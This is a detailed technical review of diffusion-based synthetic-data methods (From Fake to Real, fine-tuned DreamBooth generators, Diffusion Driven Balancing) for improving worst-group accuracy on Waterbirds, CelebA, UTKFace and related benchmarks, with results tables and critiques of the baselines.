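The proof in their supplement compares group counts, but a shorter argument also works. Adding synthetic images leaves the real ones unchanged, so among real images the class depends on the attribute exactly as before:

$$P_{\bar D}(Y\mid B,\,G=\text{real})=P_D(Y\mid B).$$

If the class were independent of the pair (B, G), the left side would be the same for every value of B, but in a biased dataset the right side varies with B.

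This makes the theorem very general but rather weak. It doesn't quantify the remaining dependence, and it would also hold if the added images were photographs from a second camera. The theorem is true whether or not a classifier can tell real images from synthetic ones, but it matters in practice only if one can, because otherwise no network could exploit the dependence. Qraitem and colleagues support the assumption that classifiers can do this with earlier work showing that diffusion models leave detectable fingerprints in their output.

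One possible fix is to apply Group DRO or resampling to groups defined by class, attribute and source together. This doubles the number of groups, which the researchers think makes optimization harder. Equal-size balancing has a more basic problem on Waterbirds. It produces no synthetic landbirds on land, so no choice of weights can correct the association between synthetic land backgrounds and waterbirds. Additive balancing leaves no group empty, but the 56 real waterbirds on land would have to make up an eighth of every balanced batch.

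FFR avoids the source cue because the network never trains on real and synthetic images in the same stage. But the second stage still uses biased data, so the network can relearn the original shortcut there. Low learning rates seem to limit this. In an earlier draft of the paper, the rates chosen for the second stage with ERM were 10 to 1,000 times lower than those for the first, so the real images adjust the pretrained network more than they retrain it.

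### Datasets, bias ratios and prompts

The experiments used two face datasets and one animal dataset. On CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, the task was to recognize smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. On UTKFace, it was to recognize gender, with age as the spurious attribute. The four classes in SpuCo Animals, which Joshi and colleagues built, are landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The spurious attribute is the background, and the rare groups include big dogs indoors and small dogs outdoors.

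Qraitem and colleagues set the bias ratio to 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9% by discarding images from the rare groups. SpuCo Animals starts at 95%, so they could not test it at 90%. Across all datasets and ratios, the comparison took more than 5,000 runs. Changing the ratio while keeping the task fixed is better than comparing different CelebA attributes, because some attributes are harder to recognize than others.

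However, discarding rare images changes both the ratio and the number of real examples left. Thinning Waterbirds to 99.9% bias would leave about three landbirds on water and one waterbird on land. Such ratios also occur without thinning. *From Fake to Real* puts the bias of CelebA's lipstick attribute at about 99.9%.

Stable Diffusion 1.4, without fine-tuning, generated all the synthetic images from the prompt template "A photo of {bias} {class}", which names both the spurious attribute and the class. FFR followed by ERM therefore requires no group labels on the training images, but whoever writes the prompts must already know the spurious attribute. Replacing ERM with a robust method in the second stage still requires that method's usual labels.

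### Results at the most extreme ratio

The earlier draft gives worst-group accuracies for every combination at a bias ratio of 99.9%:

| Robust method | Synthetic images | UTKFace | CelebA-HQ | SpuCo Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 5.9 | 37.6 | 3.7 |
| | equal-size | 33.0 | 51.3 | 54.7 |
| | additive | 23.2 | 57.3 | 39.9 |
| | FFR | 42.9 | 77.1 | 74.9 |
| Resampling | none | 29.9 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
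| | equal-size | 31.2 | 57.4 | 69.9 |
| | additive | 31.1 | 54.0 | 62.1 |
| | FFR | 49.3 | 86.4 | 74.5 |
| Group DRO | none | 23.3 | 55.2 | 8.4 |
| | equal-size | 34.6 | 66.2 | 48.5 |
| | additive | 42.3 | 60.0 | 51.4 |
| | FFR | 47.2 | 83.3 | 75.1 |
| DFR | none | 35.2 | 57.6 | 53.7 |
| | equal-size | 45.8 | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| | additive | 46.8 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| | FFR | 55.3 | 85.1 | 75.4 |

Synthetic images raised the score with every combination of scheme and method. FFR added between 37 and 71 points under ERM, but the baseline there had hardly any protection against the shortcut. On top of DFR, the best method without synthetic images on all three datasets, FFR added 20.1 points on UTKFace, 27.5 on CelebA-HQ and 21.7 on SpuCo Animals.

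The gain depended heavily on how the synthetic images were used in training. With resampling on UTKFace, the two mixed schemes added just over one point each, while FFR added 19.4 with the same number of images from the same generator. After FFR pretraining, the choice of robust method mattered less. On SpuCo Animals, all four methods scored within a point of one another. Robust training still helped on the face datasets. Resampling scored 9.3 points more than ERM on CelebA-HQ, and DFR scored 12.4 points more than ERM on UTKFace.

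Some of these gains come largely from weak baselines. Without synthetic images, Group DRO scored only 8.4% on SpuCo Animals, while resampling scored 44.0% with the same group labels, so a gain of 66.7 points over Group DRO mostly reflects a failed baseline run. The draft describes a search over learning rates only, with the L2 penalty fixed at 0.00001 on the face datasets and 0.001 on SpuCo Animals. Both values are far below the penalty of 1 in Idrissi and colleagues' best group-reweighted Waterbirds model, so a wider search might have raised these baselines considerably.

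The validation data may also have limited DFR's performance. According to the published paper's supplement, each group had at least 10 validation images, to keep the estimates of worst-group accuracy from being just noise. If the rarest validation groups were that small, DFR had only about 10 images per group for its balanced set, compared with 133 on Waterbirds. Ten images are also too few for choosing settings reliably, since an accuracy of 80% measured on them has a standard error of about 13 points.

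### What the images add at ordinary ratios

The From Fake to Real draft reports that none of the three schemes made a meaningful difference to Group DRO or DFR at 95% and 97%. Resampling without synthetic images was enough for the best result at 95%, and FFR began to improve on it at 97%. All three robust methods improved clearly at 99% and above.

The bias ratio is also about 95% in Waterbirds and in CelebA's blond class, so these experiments suggest that a generator would add little to a robust method on either benchmark. This is only an extrapolation, because the size of the rare group may matter as well as its share, and the two benchmarks differ greatly in size. The choice of generator may matter too. Basu and colleagues, in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, fine-tune theirs because general-purpose Stable Diffusion often misses a dataset's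 particular characteristics.

The published paper averages the robust methods' results over the three datasets and all bias ratios. On that average, FFR added 13 points to resampling, 13 to Group DRO and 4 to DFR. The gain for DFR must come almost entirely from the highest bias ratio, 99.9%. In the draft, FFR raised DFR by an average of 23 points at that ratio, which would add 4.6 points to an average over five ratios. The two versions searched different ranges of learning rates, so their figures do not combine exactly, but they suggest little gain at lower ratios.

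Qraitem and colleagues state in their abstract that FFR improves worst-group accuracy by "up to 20%" over the state of the art. This figure is the maximum across datasets and bias ratios, and it differs from the gain over robust training without a generator. FFR's lead over the mixed schemes was usually smaller. With ERM, averaged over bias ratios, FFR led the better mixed scheme by 16.0 points on UTKFace and 13.1 on SpuCo Animals.

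FFR's lead over the mixed schemes shrinks again when those schemes are combined with robust methods. Additive balancing averaged 52.6% with ERM and 69.0% with robust training. FFR averaged 70.3% with ERM alone and about 73% with resampling or Group DRO, roughly 4 points ahead. The same averages imply about 60% for resampling and Group DRO without synthetic images. From Fake to Real mentions no improvement from adding DFR to FFR, so DFR without synthetic images probably averaged about 66%. If so, the best system with a generator led the best one without by about 7 points, averaged over ratios that include two very extreme ones.

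### Balance, extra images and the order of training

Two variations on CelebA-HQ help to separate the effect of balance from the effect of having more images. All four scores are averages over the bias ratios, with ERM on the real data:

| Pretraining on synthetic images | Worst-group accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 58.9 | |
| same skew as the real data | 69.6 | 10.7 |
| prompts that do not name gender | 77.6 | 18.7 |
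| balanced, prompts that name gender | 82.3 | 23.4 |

Pretraining on synthetic images as skewed as the real ones added 10.7 points, nearly half of the full gain. Those points cannot come from better balance, so they presumably come from the additional pictures of smiling and unsmiling faces, and thus from what Stable Diffusion learned from its own training data. Pretraining on a similar number of real faces from outside the benchmark would have been a useful control, because it would show whether this part of the gain needs a generator.

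Naming gender in the prompt added 4.7 points. Qraitem and colleagues attribute the drop without it to gender imbalance in Stable Diffusion's output. Four-fifths of the gain remained even then, which is encouraging for cases where nobody knows the shortcut. The result may not carry over to birds, because a prompt for a waterbird will mostly return images with water in the background, whereas a prompt for smiling people will return both men and women.

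The experiments on SpuCo Animals test whether the order of the two training stages matters. Averaged over bias ratios, worst-group accuracy was 30.6% after training on the real images alone and 51.2% after training on the synthetic images alone. Training on synthetic and then real images gave 72.6%, and the reverse order gave 59.6%.

The reverse order, which ends on synthetic images, also keeps real and synthetic images apart, so the network has no more chance to exploit the difference between them than it has under FFR. Yet it did no better than equal-size balancing, which mixes them and scored 59.5%. The source cue alone therefore seems unable to explain FFR's advantage, much of which must come from finishing on real images. The researchers suggest that a network that finishes on synthetic images overfits to them.

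The mixed schemes' results on synthetic test images are better evidence for the source cue. On real SpuCo Animals images, equal-size balancing scored 59.5% and additive balancing 48.9%. On synthetic images the order reversed, with equal-size balancing at 68.7% and additive balancing at 80.7%. The group counts predict this reversal, because equal-size balancing gives the synthetic images a skew of their own, while additive balancing leaves the skew in the real images. FFR scored highest on both, with 72.6% on real images and 89.2% on synthetic ones.

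Qraitem and colleagues also plotted the networks' features in two dimensions. Real and synthetic images formed separate clusters under the mixed schemes but lay closer together under FFR. This supports the assumption that networks can distinguish real from synthetic images, but a network may represent that difference without using it to choose a class. Maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions are more direct evidence that networks use it, although they cover only a few pictures. For some synthetic dogs, networks trained under the mixed schemes relied on generation errors such as a paw with three toes.

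FFR kept its lead over the mixed schemes when the synthetic images were degraded and when the network was changed. Heavy pixelation, blur and noise in the synthetic UTKFace images lowered FFR's score from 56.2% to 50.6%, still well above the 40.2% that additive balancing reached with clean images. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50, FFR scored 82.8% on CelebA-HQ, compared with 64.9% for equal-size balancing and 54.2% without synthetic images. In the draft, neither mixed scheme caught up with FFR, even with a synthetic set up to six times the size of the real dataset.

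## Generators fine-tuned on each group, at ordinary and extreme bias

The From Fake to Real experiments did not include Waterbirds or CelebA's hair-colour task. In March 2026, Basu and colleagues published results for a similar two-stage method on both, and on UTKFace, using generators fine-tuned on each group. Group DRO beat their best generative variant on every dataset at its original bias ratio. When they raised the ratio to 99.9%, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to between 23% and 31%, while the best generative variant on each dataset scored between 67% and 85%. Much of that gap is probably real, but the Group DRO networks at the extreme ratio also show signs of poor training.

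### Four ways to generate a group

All four variants use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and produce 5,000 images per group. The simplest is direct prompting, with phrases such as "photo of a waterbird on land". This often fails, and more than half of the images from that prompt contained water, even when the researchers added "water" to a negative prompt, which lists what to leave out. Stable Diffusion's realistic photographs also look different from the pasted composites in Waterbirds.

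The second variant uses LoRA to fine-tune a separate model on each group. Each model trains on as many images as the smallest group has, which is 56 on Waterbirds, 103 on UTKFace and 1,387 on CelebA.

The third uses DreamBooth, which teaches a diffusion model one subject, such as a particular dog, from three to five photographs. It ties the subject to an invented word for use in prompts. Basu and colleagues treat a whole group as the subject and sample 100 of its images.

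But photographs of blond men vary far more than photographs of one dog. The fourth variant, clustered DreamBooth, therefore divides each group into clusters of similar images and fine-tunes one model per cluster. It measures similarity with CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to turn images and text into comparable vectors. The method uses 3 clusters per group on Waterbirds (12 fine-tuned generators in total), 5 on UTKFace (20) and 20 on CelebA (80).

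### From generated images to a classifier

CLIP also filters the output. Each generated image I, intended for class c and group g, gets the score

$$s(I)=\alpha\,\text{sim}(I,\text{“Photo of a }c\text{”})+(1-\alpha)\,\text{sim}(I,\bar z_g),$$

where sim is CLIP similarity and z̄_g is the average CLIP vector of the group's real training images. With α = 0.5, the researchers keep the best 75%, or 3,750 images per group. The text in the first term names only the class, so it cannot check whether a waterbird is on land. Only the second term depends on the group.

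Basu and colleagues then train a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on the balanced synthetic set. In the second stage, they freeze its features and refit the last layer on all the real training images, sampling equally from each class. Unlike DFR, this step does not balance the groups. From Fake to Real fine-tunes the whole network at this stage, but Basu and colleagues avoid doing so because the network could relearn the shortcut.

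The loss is half the usual classification loss and half a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images in the same class and pushes different classes apart. The contrastive half can affect training only in the first stage, because the second stage freezes the features it depends on. Adding it there raised worst-group accuracy on the extreme version of UTKFace from 50.4% to 60.5%, but changed the Waterbirds score by less than half a point. Some of the method's advantage on UTKFace therefore comes from the loss rather than the images.

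The fine-tuned variants need group labels on the training images, as Group DRO does. The validation sets are not balanced by group, so the researchers did not tune the classifier settings and used one learning rate, L2 penalty and batch size throughout.

### Group DRO leads on the original data

The table gives worst-group accuracies on the original datasets and at a bias ratio of 99.9%. The original UTKFace task, recognizing gender with age as the spurious attribute, has a bias ratio of 90%.

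| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA, original | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace, original | UTKFace, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 31.7 | 74.3 | 31.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 23.5 | 88.9 | 27.2 | 81.6 | 30.5 |
| SELF | 93.0 | 25.5 | 83.9 | 45.6 | 65.9 | 0.6 |
| FFR, rerun | 69.5 | 57.3 | 68.9 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 55.0 |
| Direct prompting | 74.6 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
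| LoRA | 86.5 | 61.5 | 82.3 | 73.5 | 68.6 | 64.5 |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 60.5 |

On the original data, Group DRO leads the best generative variant by 2.1 points on Waterbirds, 4.8 on CelebA and 5.6 on UTKFace. If the worst groups are the usual ones, the first two gaps are about 13 images of waterbirds on land and 9 of blond men. Neither gap is much larger than its standard error, which is about 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 3.6 on CelebA if the methods' errors are independent. Still, Group DRO leads on all three datasets, and the comparison leaves out DFR, which scored 88.3% to 90.4% on CelebA in earlier work.

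Tuning probably favours Group DRO here. Its worst-group and average accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA match those that *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) used as a reference for its own method, so they are probably published results from tuned networks. The generative method had no hyperparameter search. A search might close some of the gap.

Fine-tuning the generator helped on these datasets. DreamBooth scored 14.7 points higher than direct prompting on Waterbirds, and clustered DreamBooth scored 7.7 points higher on CelebA and 14.0 higher on UTKFace. But on UTKFace, clustered DreamBooth was the only generative variant to beat ERM, by just 1.7 points.

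The images from clustered DreamBooth were good enough to nearly replace real ones in training the classifier. Before the second stage, the classifier had seen no real benchmark images, yet it scored 87.4% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. The second stage refitted its last layer on real images and added only 0.7 and 0.2 points, respectively. However, the generators had trained on real images from every group, so these results do not show that the benchmark's data were unnecessary.

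### Why the order reverses at 99.9%

Reweighting and Group DRO need rare images to emphasize, and at 99.9% almost none remain. If one reaches that ratio by discarding images from the rare groups, these numbers are left:

| Rare group | Original | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| waterbirds on land | 56 | 1 |
| landbirds on water | 184 | 3 or 4 |
| blond men | 1,387 | 23 |
| women with other hair | 71,629 | 67 |
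| men in UTKFace | 103 | 1 |
| girls in UTKFace | 636 | 6 |

The change is especially large on CelebA, where women make up 52% of the people without blond hair in the original training images. At 99.9%, nearly everyone without blond hair is a man, so both classes are skewed instead of only one.

On Waterbirds, the balancing weight for a waterbird on land rises from 21.4 to about 1,140, and all of that weight falls on one photograph. Under reweighting or Group DRO, a network can memorize that photograph and learn nothing about other waterbirds on land. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, a 2022 paper on applying Group DRO only to the last layer, supports this explanation. It reports that removing images from the common groups hardly affected worst-group accuracy, and suggests that the supply of rare examples matters most.

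A generator can produce the missing combination without examples of it to fine-tune on. Basu and colleagues make blond men with models fine-tuned on blond women, and waterbirds on land with models fine-tuned on waterbirds on water. Fine-tuning gives the images the look of the benchmark, and the prompt adds men or land, which Stable Diffusion had already learned to draw. For the DreamBooth variants, leaving the invented word out of these prompts gave more accurate pictures. Between the original and extreme versions, Clustered DreamBooth lost only 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA, while Group DRO lost 67.9 and 61.7.

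Direct prompting also remained effective, as expected, since its images do not depend on the benchmark's training set. Averaged over the three datasets at 99.9%, it scored 71.6%, ahead of LoRA at 66.5%. Ordinary DreamBooth averaged 76.0% and the clustered version 75.5%, so the extra generators did not improve the average at this ratio.

### How well trained were the baselines?

At 99.9%, Group DRO has lower worst-group accuracy than ERM on all three datasets. Its average accuracy is also lower on Waterbirds, but higher on CelebA and UTKFace. Group DRO is designed to protect the worst group, so it should not normally do worse on that group than ordinary training. Qraitem and colleagues, who searched over learning rates, found that Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on all three datasets at the same ratio.

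Basu and colleagues ran Group DRO with existing code but do not report the settings, which can greatly affect the results. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* reports that Group DRO failed completely on CelebA with an L2 penalty of 1. Settings that work when the smallest group has 56 images may not work when it has only one.

The UTKFace averages give a more specific reason for doubt. If Group DRO's reported average of 50.3% is the plain mean over the four groups, the four accuracies add up to 201.2. Each rare group scored at least 30.5%, so the two common groups averaged at most 70%. The same calculation gives at most 67% for ERM. A network that had learned to use age as a shortcut would be right on nearly all images in the common groups. These networks apparently did poorly even on those easy images, which suggests too little training or too much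 regularization. By contrast, Qraitem and colleagues' ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 5.9% and an average of 51.3%, so its common groups could have averaged up to about 97%.

The table's averages do not all use the same definition. ERM's average of 94.9% on the original CelebA data cannot be a plain mean of the four groups, because with one group at 47.8%, that mean could be at most 87.0%. For UTKFace, however, weighting the groups by their share of the training images would imply even lower accuracy on the common groups, at about 50%.

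Better tuning would probably improve the baselines, but not enough to match the generative methods. In Qraitem and colleagues' experiments on UTKFace at 99.9% bias, DFR was the best method without synthetic images, scoring 35.2%. Clustered DreamBooth scored 25 points higher and direct prompting 33 points higher, although the two teams may have split the data differently. On Waterbirds, the most useful missing comparison is DFR with the standard validation set, which would still contain 133 waterbirds on land.

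Basu and colleagues also tried Group DRO after pretraining on clustered DreamBooth images. At 99.9% bias, this scored 81.8% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA, which is 58.3 and 37.2 points above Group DRO alone. Refitting only the last layer after the same pretraining did better, scoring 84.2% and 81.8%. Group DRO may have done worse because the network relearned the shortcut or because the settings were again unsuitable. The researchers did not report this combination on the original datasets, so their results don't directly show what the images add to Group DRO at ordinary bias.

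### The rerun of From Fake to Real

On the original datasets, direct prompting with last-layer retraining beat the rerun of FFR by an average of 2.4 points. Basu and colleagues credit the last-layer retraining, but their own scores after each stage do not support that:

| Method and stage | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFR, synthetic images only | 45.3 | 48.9 | 66.1 |
| FFR, after real images | 69.5 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
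| Direct prompting, synthetic images only | 65.4 | 78.3 | 68.0 |
| Direct prompting, after real images | 74.6 | 76.4 | 62.0 |

Before either classifier used a real image, FFR trailed direct prompting by 20 points on Waterbirds and 29 on CelebA. FFR then gained more from the real images than direct prompting did on every dataset. Direct prompting's advantage must therefore come from the first stage, where the prompts, the filter, the loss and the training settings could all have contributed.

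Closer resemblance to real photographs is an unlikely explanation. On CelebA, FFR's images were closer to the real ones than those from direct prompting in three of the four groups, as measured by Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two image sets have more similar feature distributions.

At 99.9% bias on CelebA, the rerun scored 22.8% on the worst group, below ERM, and averaged 47.7%, worse than guessing. Qraitem and colleagues' FFR network scored 77.1% at that ratio, but on a different task, recognizing smiles. They tuned the learning rate for each dataset and bias ratio, as well as whether to freeze the batch normalization layers, which rescale features during training. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that FFR needs extensive tuning but describe no such search for the rerun, so its CelebA result is weak evidence against FFR. On UTKFace, where the task is the same, the rerun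 scored 55.0%, better than the 42.9% in Qraitem and colleagues' draft.

### One training stage or two

The next table compares ways of using the clustered DreamBooth images on the original datasets.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images only | 87.4 | 83.9 | 66.9 |
| One stage: all real images plus balanced synthetic ones | 77.9 | 48.3 | 74.8 |
| One stage: real and synthetic images balanced together | 79.1 | 46.7 | 70.4 |
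| Two stages: last layer on all real images | 88.1 | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| Two stages: last layer on balanced real images | 87.4 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
| Two stages: whole network on balanced real images | 87.7 | 88.8 | 74.6 |

Adding all the real images to the synthetic training set lowered worst-group accuracy by 9.5 points on Waterbirds and by 35.6 points on CelebA, to 48.3%, about the same as ERM. The drop on CelebA could be due to real images outnumbering synthetic ones, since there are 162,770 real training images and only 15,000 in the filtered synthetic set. Even in the combined set, men would make up just 16% of blond people. But balancing the combined set did not help, so group sizes cannot be the whole explanation. Basu and colleagues suspect a mismatch between real and synthetic images, which is consistent with the argument in From Fake to Real that a classifier can exploit the difference.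 UTKFace is an exception, since the first one-stage scheme was only 1.2 points behind the main method there.

Fine-tuning the whole network on balanced real images raised the CelebA score to 88.8%, nearly matching Group DRO's 88.9%. This second stage uses 5,548 real images, 1,387 from each group. Ordinary group subsampling trains on a set of the same size and composition without synthetic pretraining, and scored 85.6% in Idrissi and colleagues' tuned experiments. The 3.2-point difference is about six images of blond men, which is within sampling error, and it also reflects differences between the two teams' training methods. On Waterbirds, subsampling scored higher, at 89.1% to 87.7%. At ordinary bias, synthetic pretraining therefore has no clear advantage over discarding surplus real images.

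### The number and choice of images

Generating more images made little difference on Waterbirds. With totals from 5,000 to 20,000 images, DreamBooth scored between 88.2% and 89.3%, and the clustered version between 87.8% and 88.8%. DreamBooth's 89.3% in the main comparison matches its result for 5,000 images in total, although the stated number was 5,000 per group, or 20,000 in total. With 20,000 images it scored 88.3%, which would widen Group DRO's lead from 2.1 points to 3.1.

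The evidence that the CLIP filter helps is mixed. Selecting images with the filter instead of at random improved clustered DreamBooth by about 3 points on each dataset. But on Waterbirds, keeping every image scored 88.1%, the same as the filtered set and 3.2 points above random selection. Since the number of images hardly matters, random selection should have scored about as well as keeping them all, so the filter's benefit on Waterbirds may be mostly variation between runs. At 99.9% bias, however, filtering scored 2.4 points higher than keeping every image.

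### Why UTKFace went wrong

On the original UTKFace data, ordinary DreamBooth scored 57.9%, over 16 points below ERM. Its pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and demographic backgrounds. Fine-tuning on separate clusters produced more varied faces and raised the score to 76.0%.

At 99.9% bias, clustered DreamBooth's worst-group accuracy fell to 60.5%, with girls as the worst group, and direct prompting did better than every fine-tuned variant. Basu and colleagues found that many of the images meant to show girls were grey, looked unlike the dataset or showed boys. Because they had so few real pictures of girls to compare against, they had set α to 1 in the filter, which removed the check for resemblance to the group. The filter then only compared each image with the class name, so a grey or otherwise unsuitable picture of a girl could pass.

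The choice of source images made these failures more harmful. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the generator starts from the right class and changes the spurious attribute. If it fails to replace the water behind a waterbird, the picture still has the correct class label but does not help balance the groups. On UTKFace, the researchers generated girls from models fine-tuned on boys, and men from models fine-tuned on women, so the generator has to change gender, which is the class. A failed attempt to generate a girl is a picture of a boy labelled "female", which teaches the classifier the wrong answer.

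## Repainting the object in majority images: Diffusion Driven Balancing

On UTKFace, Basu and colleagues' generators did the most harm when they failed to change the person's class. Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB) changes the class deliberately, taking common images, such as landbirds on land, and repainting the object as the other class while keeping the background. In *DDB* (2025), Parast, Azam and Akhtar reported worst-group accuracies of 93.0% on Waterbirds, 85.8% on CelebA and 81.2% on MetaShift, compared with 92.9%, 88.3% and 72.8% for DFR. An earlier method that recombines parts of real images, without a generator, comes within 4 points of DDB on all three datasets. A 2026 paper lists DDB at only 88.4% on Waterbirds.

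### One landbird photograph, step by step

DDB uses Stable Diffusion 2 as its generator. It first uses textual inversion to learn a new word for each class from 20 to 40 example images, then puts that word in prompts such as "a photo of a [new word] bird".

DDB selects the images with the lowest loss in each class because most of them come from the common groups. This requires no group labels. For example, an ERM network confidently classifies a sparrow in a bamboo forest as a landbird, so the image has a low loss. Of the 1,300 landbirds selected, 1,292 were on land. For waterbirds, the reported group counts add up to all 1,113 in the training set, including the 56 on land, so no real selection took place.

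A segmentation tool called LangSAM, which finds whatever object a text prompt names, receives the prompt "bird" and returns a mask M that is 1 on the sparrow and 0 elsewhere. The diffusion model then adds noise only inside the mask. If z₀ is the compressed form of the photograph, the noisy version at step t is

$$z_t=z_0+M\odot\Big[\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon-\big(1-\sqrt{a_t}\big)\,z_0\Big],$$

where ε is random noise, a_t shrinks from 1 towards zero as t grows, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. Outside the mask, where M is 0, only z₀ is left. The bamboo stays fixed while the model removes the noise from the rest, guided by the learned word for waterbirds. If this works, the picture now shows a waterbird in a bamboo forest, and DDB labels it "waterbird".

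DDB then runs two automatic checks for failures, both using the ERM network. The first discards the picture if the probability that the network still gives to "landbird" is no lower than the average for real landbirds in the training set.

The second check uses integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in a network's output among the pixels. With x the original photograph, x′ the repainted one and f the network's score for "waterbird", pixel k receives

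$$\text{IG}_k=(x'_k-x_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x+\alpha(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha.$$

DDB adds up these values inside the mask and keeps the picture only if the total exceeds a threshold. The values over the whole image add up to f(x′) − f(x), and repainting changes little outside the mask, so the total inside it is roughly the rise in the waterbird score. The threshold on Waterbirds is 1, and a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so f must be the raw score before conversion to a probability. A grey smudge in place of the sparrow might pass the first check because it looks less like a landbird, but it should fail the second because it looks no more like a waterbird.

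Both checks have the weakness of relying on the network that DDB is supposed to correct. A flawless image of a waterbird in bamboo can fail if the network treats bamboo as overwhelming evidence for a landbird. Such images are probably among the most useful for retraining.

The remaining pictures join the training set, and the whole ERM network trains further at a very low learning rate. According to the supplement to *DDB*, the loss on Waterbirds is

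$$L=L_{\text{train}}+6\,L_{\text{new landbirds}}+10\,L_{\text{new waterbirds}},$$

where each term is an average over the relevant images in the batch. The ordinary training loss therefore has only 1/17 of the total weight, about 6%. The other 94% falls on repainted images, nearly all of which have a misleading background.

As with equal-size balancing, the network could predict the class that matches the background on real images and the other class on repainted ones, and it would be right on about 95% of the training images. The test score of 93.0% shows that it did not. One likely reason is that retraining starts from an ERM network and changes it only in small steps. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ERM networks learn good bird features.

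### Scores against DFR

The natural control for DDB is *Decompose-and-Compose* (DaC; Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024). Parast worked on both methods. The table shows worst-group accuracies, with separate ERM rows because the two papers report different starting networks.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, as reported for DaC | 70.8 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| ERM, as reported for DDB | 74.6 | 42.2 | 67.0 |
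| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| DaC | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| DDB without the two checks | 91.3 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| DDB | 93.0 | 85.8 | 81.2 |

On Waterbirds, DDB's lead over DFR in worst-group accuracy amounts to less than one of the 642 test images of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, DDB trails DFR by 2.5 points, or four to five images of blond men. Its average accuracy on CelebA is also lower, at 87.3% compared with 91.3% for DFR.

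MetaShift is the only dataset where DDB clearly leads. The gap of 8.4 points is about twice its standard error if the methods are treated as independent, but the small validation set puts DFR at a particular disadvantage. A balanced subset for fitting the last layer contains at most 68 images, compared with 532 on Waterbirds. DDB retrains on the full training set and needs the validation images mainly for tuning.

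### What the generator adds to Decompose-and-Compose

DaC also puts a waterbird in the sparrow's forest, but it cuts the waterbird out of another training photograph. To find the bird, it computes an attribution map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the ERM network's prediction. It then hides the least influential pixels in steps of 20% of the image. The loss stays low until the hidden area includes pixels the network relies on, and DaC stops at the bend in the loss curve.

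Call the resulting masks m_i for the waterbird photograph and m_j for the sparrow's. The composite image is

$$\hat x=m_i x_i+(1-m_i)(1-m_j)x_j+(1-m_i)\,m_j\,b.$$

The first term pastes in the waterbird and the second keeps the forest. The third fills the rest of the sparrow's outline with b, the average colour of the batch. DaC then retrains only the last layer on real images and composites. For Waterbirds, it gives the loss on composites ten times the weight of the loss on real images.

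An attribution map may highlight the shortcut instead of the object, so Noohdani and colleagues try both interpretations and keep the one with the higher worst-group validation accuracy. On Waterbirds, treating the highlighted region as the bird gave 88.4% and treating it as the background gave 22.6%. On CelebA, the same two choices gave 84.6% and 83.9%, which suggests that the masks did not separate the hair from the rest of the image.

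CelebA is also where DDB has its largest lead over DaC, 3.9 points. A generator could plausibly help here because hair colour is correlated with hairstyle as well as gender. Noohdani and colleagues count wavy hair in 46% of blond people and 29% of the others. Pasting a blond woman's hair onto a man's portrait keeps her hairstyle, whereas DDB can repaint the man's own short hair. The supplement to *DDB* shows examples of short, straight blond hair generated by this repainting. However, 3.9 points corresponds to only seven of the 180 blond men in the test set.

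DDB leads by less on the other two datasets, by 0.7 points on Waterbirds and 2.9 on MetaShift. On MetaShift, DDB started from a different ERM network, taken from *Discover and Cure*, whose reported worst-group accuracy was 5.7 points higher than that of DaC's network. This higher starting accuracy may account for DDB's lead. On Waterbirds, Noohdani and colleagues also ran DFR on their own ERM network and obtained 92.3%, the same as DaC.

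Besides using a different generator from DaC, DDB adds a dedicated segmentation tool and two checks on its output, and it retrains the whole network. Without the two checks, DDB falls 1.0 point behind DaC on Waterbirds and 0.2 behind on CelebA, so the repainted images alone had no advantage on either dataset. A cleaner test would retrain the same layers of the same network, once on DaC's composites and once on DDB's repainted images.

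DDB also takes longer. On an A100 GPU, generating and checking the images took one hour for Waterbirds, five hours for CelebA and half an hour for MetaShift, not counting the time to train the new words. On Waterbirds, DaC's retraining took 19 minutes and DFR's took 4.

### Where the group labels enter

DDB does not require group labels on the training images, but Parast and colleagues used group labels on the validation images to tune the number of selected images and the two loss weights by worst-group accuracy. Each weight could be any whole number from 1 to 10. On MetaShift, a single validation cat changes its group's accuracy by 2.9 points, so the tuning there was very noisy. The MetaShift validation images also show shelves, as the test images do, so the settings were fitted to the test context.

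Learning the new words can also involve labels. The 20 to 40 example images per class come from rare groups, so the word for waterbirds is learned from waterbirds on land, which keeps water out of its meaning. Using rare groups also limits the damage from segmentation errors. If the mask for a blond woman's hair includes her face, a word learned from women with other hair colours will still produce a woman's face.

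Parast and colleagues find these examples either by group label in the validation set or by high loss in the training set. The first option uses validation labels for training as well as tuning, as DFR does, but their results table marks this only for DFR. DDB can thus use the same labels as DFR, and it also uses a diffusion model and a segmentation tool, both trained on large external datasets.

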